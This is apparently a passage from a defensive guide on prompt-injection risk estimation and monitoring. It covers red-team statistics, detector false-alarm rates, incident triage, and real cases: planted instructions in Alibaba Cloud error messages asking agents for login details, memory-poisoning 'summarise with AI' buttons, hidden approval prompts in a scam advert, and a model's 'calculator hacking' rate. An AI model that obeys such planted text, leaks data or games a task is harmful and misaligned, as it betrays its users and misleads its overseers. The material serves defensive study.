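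The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The researchers expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, including how well the simulation reproduced tools. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, but they did better for behaviours whose rates changed considerably.

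Before checking the results, the team set a threshold of about 0.003%, the lowest rate at which it expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. The 3/*n* rule gives the same figure for 100,000 clean conversations. But the data excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts provide little evidence about an assistant that reads a company's documents.

### The answer depends on how testers divide the kinds

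The red team's 3% depends on how it sorted the 400 attacks. Sorting them another way gives a very different result.

| How the testers sort 400 successful attacks | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| All as prompt injection | 0 | 0% |
| By technique and entry point | 12 | 3% |
| By exact wording, with no two alike | 400 | 100% |

All of these results are calculated correctly, but the top and bottom rows don't help a developer. The top row shows that the team has found only prompt injection, and the bottom row shows that attackers can always write another sentence. In the Arena competition, for example, the 63 successes from one participant's template could count as one kind or 63.

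A practical rule is to count two attacks as the same kind if one patch should stop both. The team should settle on this rule before it sees the results, since otherwise it could lower the estimate by merging a few categories. Retesting after a patch checks whether the grouping was right.

### Attackers do not sample at random

All these methods assume that the tests resemble what will happen later. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) shows that the Good-Turing fraction estimates the chance that a new user will meet an unreported defect if the reports come from a random sample of users. When the reports come from a testing program, it describes only what that program is likely to find.

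Public vulnerability databases are unsuitable for either purpose because they usually list a defect once, no matter how many people encounter it, so almost everything in them would count as seen once. The fraction is too high on average, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound for users, despite the paper's title. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value in only 57% of runs. A company that wants a safety margin has to add one for sampling error.

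An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. Suppose only one ordinary email in a million would mislead the assistant. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that email can send it every day, and the assistant may fail every time.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) therefore limits the claim to attackers with no more resources than the tester and no better tool. The estimate also covers only flaws that the tester can reach and recognise. If testers never use speaker notes, their chance ε of discovering a flaw there is zero, and no number of findings elsewhere will reveal the gap. Testers who miss the spreadsheet's misleading number format will record the assistant's wrong price as correct.

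Red-teamers also change their behaviour as they learn. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied automated testers whose chance of finding a given error rises over time, and developed estimators that allow for this. People may distort the figures in the opposite direction. When competitors reuse a successful template, the share of kinds seen once falls, and the product looks more thoroughly tested than it is.

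*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by drawing prompts at random from a distribution defined in advance. The program then concentrates on prompts that produce increasingly severe behaviour. It records the probability of passing each step and multiplies these probabilities. For example, if one prompt in ten passes each of three steps, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000.

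The researchers tested 12 models for excessively long answers and ten of them for endless repetition, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. The probabilities of these failures varied substantially when the researchers changed the prompt distribution, and they warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use. Ordinary red-teaming can find equally severe failures, but it can't be used to estimate how probable they are, because it searches for prompts that cause failures.

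### Decisions the estimates can support

The estimates can help a company decide whether to continue with a testing method. At 3%, its red team needs about 33 successful attacks to find one new kind. After another 400 successful attacks, it would need about 90. By then the company might learn more from testers with a different method, such as people who know procurement, than from more of the same attacks.

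They can also show a buyer how little a clean result may mean. A vendor that reports no successful attacks in 200 independent trials has shown only that the attack success rate under that test's conditions is probably below 1.5%. Two versions of an assistant are easier to compare if the testers draw fresh attacks from the same source for both and sort them by the same rule.

Sometimes testing cannot establish that an error is rare enough to accept. If the company can accept a wrong change of bank details only once in a million requests, it would need three million trials without an error, and even those would not account for an attacker who searches for a request that causes one. It would do better to have an employee confirm every change with the supplier by phone.

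## What monitoring of deployed systems can reveal

Red-teaming and statistical estimates depend on how closely the tests resemble real use. Monitoring examines the questions that officers actually ask, the documents that strangers send, and what the assistant does with them. But it can only reveal what the application records and someone knows how to recognise.

### What to record

If the purchasing company's assistant gives a wrong bank account number, the cause might be a planted email, an outdated document or a hallucination. The answer alone doesn't show which, so an investigator has to retrace the request step by step. To make this possible, the application needs to record each step.

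| Record | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| The request, who sent it and how it arrived | A prompt that came from a link and not from the officer, as in Reprompt |
| The retrieved passages, with each document's identifier, author and date | A stranger's email or last year's price list behind a wrong answer |
| The output, before and after filtering | Private data, outside links or a missing reference to a source |
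| Tool calls and their results, including failed calls | An action that the request did not call for |
| Outgoing connections, with the full address | Data leaving through an image or a link |
| Changes to memory, with their source | An instruction that takes effect weeks later |

The records need a shared request number. Otherwise the company may have the email in one log and the suspicious connection in another, with nothing to link them. A checklist from NHIMG, a trade site, adds the model's version and the guardrail's result to the items to record. The version matters because an upgrade can remove protection that the old model had.

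David C recommends watching failed calls, which are easy to overlook, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. LLMail-Inject supports this advice, since the teams that beat its text classifier needed 89 attempts on average.

### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

One type of detector compares text with known attacks, either by searching for particular phrases or by using a model trained on examples. Its alarms are easy to explain, but it can miss reworded attacks and flag harmless text that discusses attacks. When Google searched the public web for common injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles.

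Training only partly fixes this problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure combining the share of attacks it caught and the share of its alarms that were correct. It still flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts collected from public sources. Extra training on harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the study, but many remained on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts, so ordinary supplier emails would probably cause fewer false alarms, but a warning from the company's IT department about planted instructions might well set off the detector.

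The other type of detector flags departures from normal behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) flags tool calls that come in an unexpected order or do not fit together logically. If the purchasing assistant normally searches for a contract and then answers, a search followed by an email to an unfamiliar address would stand out. The method therefore has a chance of catching attacks that nobody has seen before, including those on uncatalogued flaws. But it could also flag a legitimate new task, and it could miss a false price in an otherwise normal answer, because the sequence of calls would not change.

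Published scores for these detectors can be misleading. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that no evaluation varied that share. They then tested several detectors of their own at more realistic rates. One ranked a hijacked session above a normal one about 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. That number ranged from about 8 to 25 depending only on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

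The ranking of the detectors also reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data, so the best detector in an ordinary test became a poor choice. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this. None of the detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo after training on a different benchmark, although one was nearly perfect when trained on AgentDojo itself.

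AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, performed better after the change. It uses a language model to check whether each of the assistant's actions serves a purpose other than the user's request. The model is not shown what the tools returned, so planted text cannot address the monitor directly. AlignmentCheck ranked hijacked sessions above normal ones 93% of the time, but with an open model and a 2% attack rate, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been false.

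### Why most alarms are false

Two attacks in every hundred sessions would be a very high rate for most companies. Suppose instead that a large organisation's assistants retrieve a million documents a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19

False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are true: 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

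The detector classifies almost every document correctly, but about 98% of its alarms are false because harmless documents outnumber malicious ones by nearly 50,000 to one. If each alarm took five minutes to check, checking them all would take 85 hours a day, or the work of about eleven people.

Catching all 20 malicious documents would raise the share of true alarms only to 2.0%. Reducing the false alarms helps far more.

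| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a system that screens every tool result processes far more harmless text than planted text. That rate is stricter than the one in many tests, but it corresponds to the top row of the table. The researchers set the detection threshold for the 1% rate on the same harmless texts they used for evaluation. A company has to set its threshold in advance, so its false-alarm rate could be higher.

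A second detector can make the workload manageable. If it reviews the 1,019 alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, about 18 true and 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. A second text filter may wrongly flag the same IT warning as the first, whereas a check on what the assistant did after reading the document adds new information.

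At the purchasing company, with 500 questions a day and ten passages per question, the same rates would produce five false alarms a day and one malicious passage about every ten days. Its analyst could check every alarm, but would dismiss around 50 harmless passages for each real attack and might stop looking carefully.

### Planted text in real use

The figure of 20 in a million is invented, but planted text on the open web is about as rare. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches, and reviewers confirmed 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. More than half of the matches were false alarms, even with such explicit phrases.

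After adding results from two other search services, the researchers had 15,387 injections, of which only 13 sought private data or system prompts. More than half tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Thousands tried to protect a site's content or expose automated visitors. Site owners had written most of the injections. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

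Khodayari and colleagues also gave 13 models a sample of 100 injected pages to summarise. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in 1.1% when they received the page's full code. The code often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers. Plain text lacks that clue, and so does the output of an indexing program that extracts only the text from documents. The closed commercial models complied in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

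The survey gives a lower bound, because it searched for known phrases and could not detect pages that show an injection only to AI visitors. It also provides little evidence about company mailboxes, where an attacker can choose the recipient. Google's scans of the same public web archive found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from a very small number. Google also saw few signs of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published.

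Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found a more commercial use of planted text when they examined links in email traffic. Over 60 days, they identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, placed behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free software made the buttons easy to add.

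A pump supplier could use such a button to influence an assistant's answers to every later question about pumps. Companies were already trying to do this, but the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined did not test for it. Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories but not how many succeeded, and reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

In December 2026, a developer noticed instructions planted in Alibaba Cloud's error messages. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary requests through the company's official command-line tool began to fail after about an hour. Some of the replies contained instructions for the AI agent to send back the computer's login name and internet address, along with the agent's task and operating instructions.

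The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the replies came from the company's domain. They appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying text. Another forum user could not reproduce them. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts and said a high rate of requests had triggered them as a response to suspected automated abuse. A high request rate does not explain why a single request also triggered one. The company promised to stop sending countermeasures as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

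The text came from a trusted supplier over a secure connection, so a detector that checked only whether the source was genuine would have let it through.

Criminals have also tried planted text. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement found in the company's web monitoring data. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real advertising system.

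These reports show that people plant instructions, but not how often deployed assistants follow them. None attributes the discovery to an alarm built into an assistant. Evidence that attacks can succeed still comes mostly from researchers' demonstrations, such as EchoLeak.

### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose an officer at the purchasing company asks when the next pumps will arrive. The assistant answers correctly, then tries to email a contract to an address that nobody at the company has used. The attempt fails because the assistant lacks permission, and the monitor raises an alarm.

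An analyst first decides whether the alarm is real, a step known as triage. This one looks real because the officer's request did not mention sending anything, and one of the retrieved passages came from an outside email that contained instructions for the model. If the officer had asked the assistant to send the contract to a new supplier, the same alarm would have been false.

Before repairing the system, the analyst contains the attack. The analyst saves the records, suspends the assistant's email tool, and removes the planted message from both the mailbox and the search index, which keeps its own copy. The analyst also checks the assistant's memory and uses the document identifiers in the log to find every other request that retrieved the message. The officers who made those requests may have received altered answers without triggering an alarm, and nobody could trace them if the log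 lacked those identifiers.

The team then looks for variants, beginning with similar messages in other mailboxes. It also writes new versions of the attack to find out how much of that class of attack still works. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar routine for Google's office products, in which the security team reproduces each newly discovered attack, checks whether it is a duplicate, assigns it to someone and generates variants automatically.

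Google makes quick fixes through configuration changes, such as blocking a text pattern, while it retrains its model-based defences, which takes longer. The purchasing company could similarly block the suspicious address within minutes. That would stop only emails to that address, so the developers should then add a rule that the assistant may email only addresses that appear in the officer's own request or that the officer confirms.

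Before restoring the email tool, the team runs a regression test to check that the repair works and has not broken anything else. It repeats the original attack and its variants several times and runs genuine supplier emails through the system. Google runs its simulated attacks with and without the new defence, which helps show whether the defence caused the improvement. It also keeps some variants out of the training data so it can test the defence on them.

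Finally, the attack, its variants and the harmless emails go into the permanent test set. The company's catalogue gets an entry recording the builders' mistaken assumption that only an officer's request would start an email. If no existing class describes the flaw, the entry adds one so that the next team can test for it.

### Measuring whether the cycle works

Time to detection runs from when the assistant first retrieves the planted text to when someone recognises the attack. Time to containment runs from that recognition until the attack can do no more harm. Both should fall as monitoring improves, but time to detection includes only attacks that someone eventually finds. Finding an attack that went unnoticed for six months therefore raises the average, even though it is better to have found it.

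The company can get a fairer measure by sending itself harmless test injections without warning the analysts. If they notice 14 out of 20, the estimated detection rate for that kind of test is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%.

The recurrence rate is the share of repaired flaws for which a variant of the attack succeeds within a fixed period after the repair, such as 90 days. It shows whether patches fix a whole class of flaws or only individual instances. The company has to decide in advance what counts as the same flaw and keep testing after each repair, because otherwise the rate will miss recurrences. It should also count the incidents that outsiders reported before its own monitor raised an alarm.

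Gavish gives no detection times or recurrence rates for Google's products. The account's only figure, a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, measures how much data the process produces, not how well it protects users.

### What the records leave out

A customer's records cover only its own side of the service, so they miss data leaked from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak. A company that rents its assistant can monitor for such leaks only if the vendor shares the relevant records.

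Delayed effects are hard to connect to their cause. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads hidden text that names a fake travel agency as the official provider, and stores this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the agency. Neither event looks unusual alone. Microsoft's suggested searches for memory manipulation cover at most 30 days of raw data, so they could miss the original click.

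Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the user confirmed it. These records would help an investigator even after the ordinary logs had expired, but they would help less with gradual changes in the assistant's answers. If the assistant began to favour one pump supplier slightly, each recommendation might still be defensible. The company would have to compare hundreds of answers over time to see the shift, and a real change in prices could still explain it.

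Keeping everything for longer creates a different risk. The documentation for llmshieldr, a guardrail package for R, warns that its audit logs can contain sensitive prompts, retrieved text and outputs. At the purchasing company, a full log would hold contract prices and the question about the reorganisation, and an analyst without access to the original files might be able to read them. The company could restrict access and delete the full text sooner than the document identifiers, but an identifier is of little use if the attacker has since changed or deleted the document.

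An absence of alarms is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a detector catches 10% of attacks of a new kind, the chance that it misses all of three independent attacks is 0.9³, or about 73%. Mistakes that involve no attacker may never raise an alarm. An assistant that quotes last year's price list retrieves a genuine document, answers the question and makes no suspicious network connection, so a supplier who is paid the wrong amount may be the first to notice.
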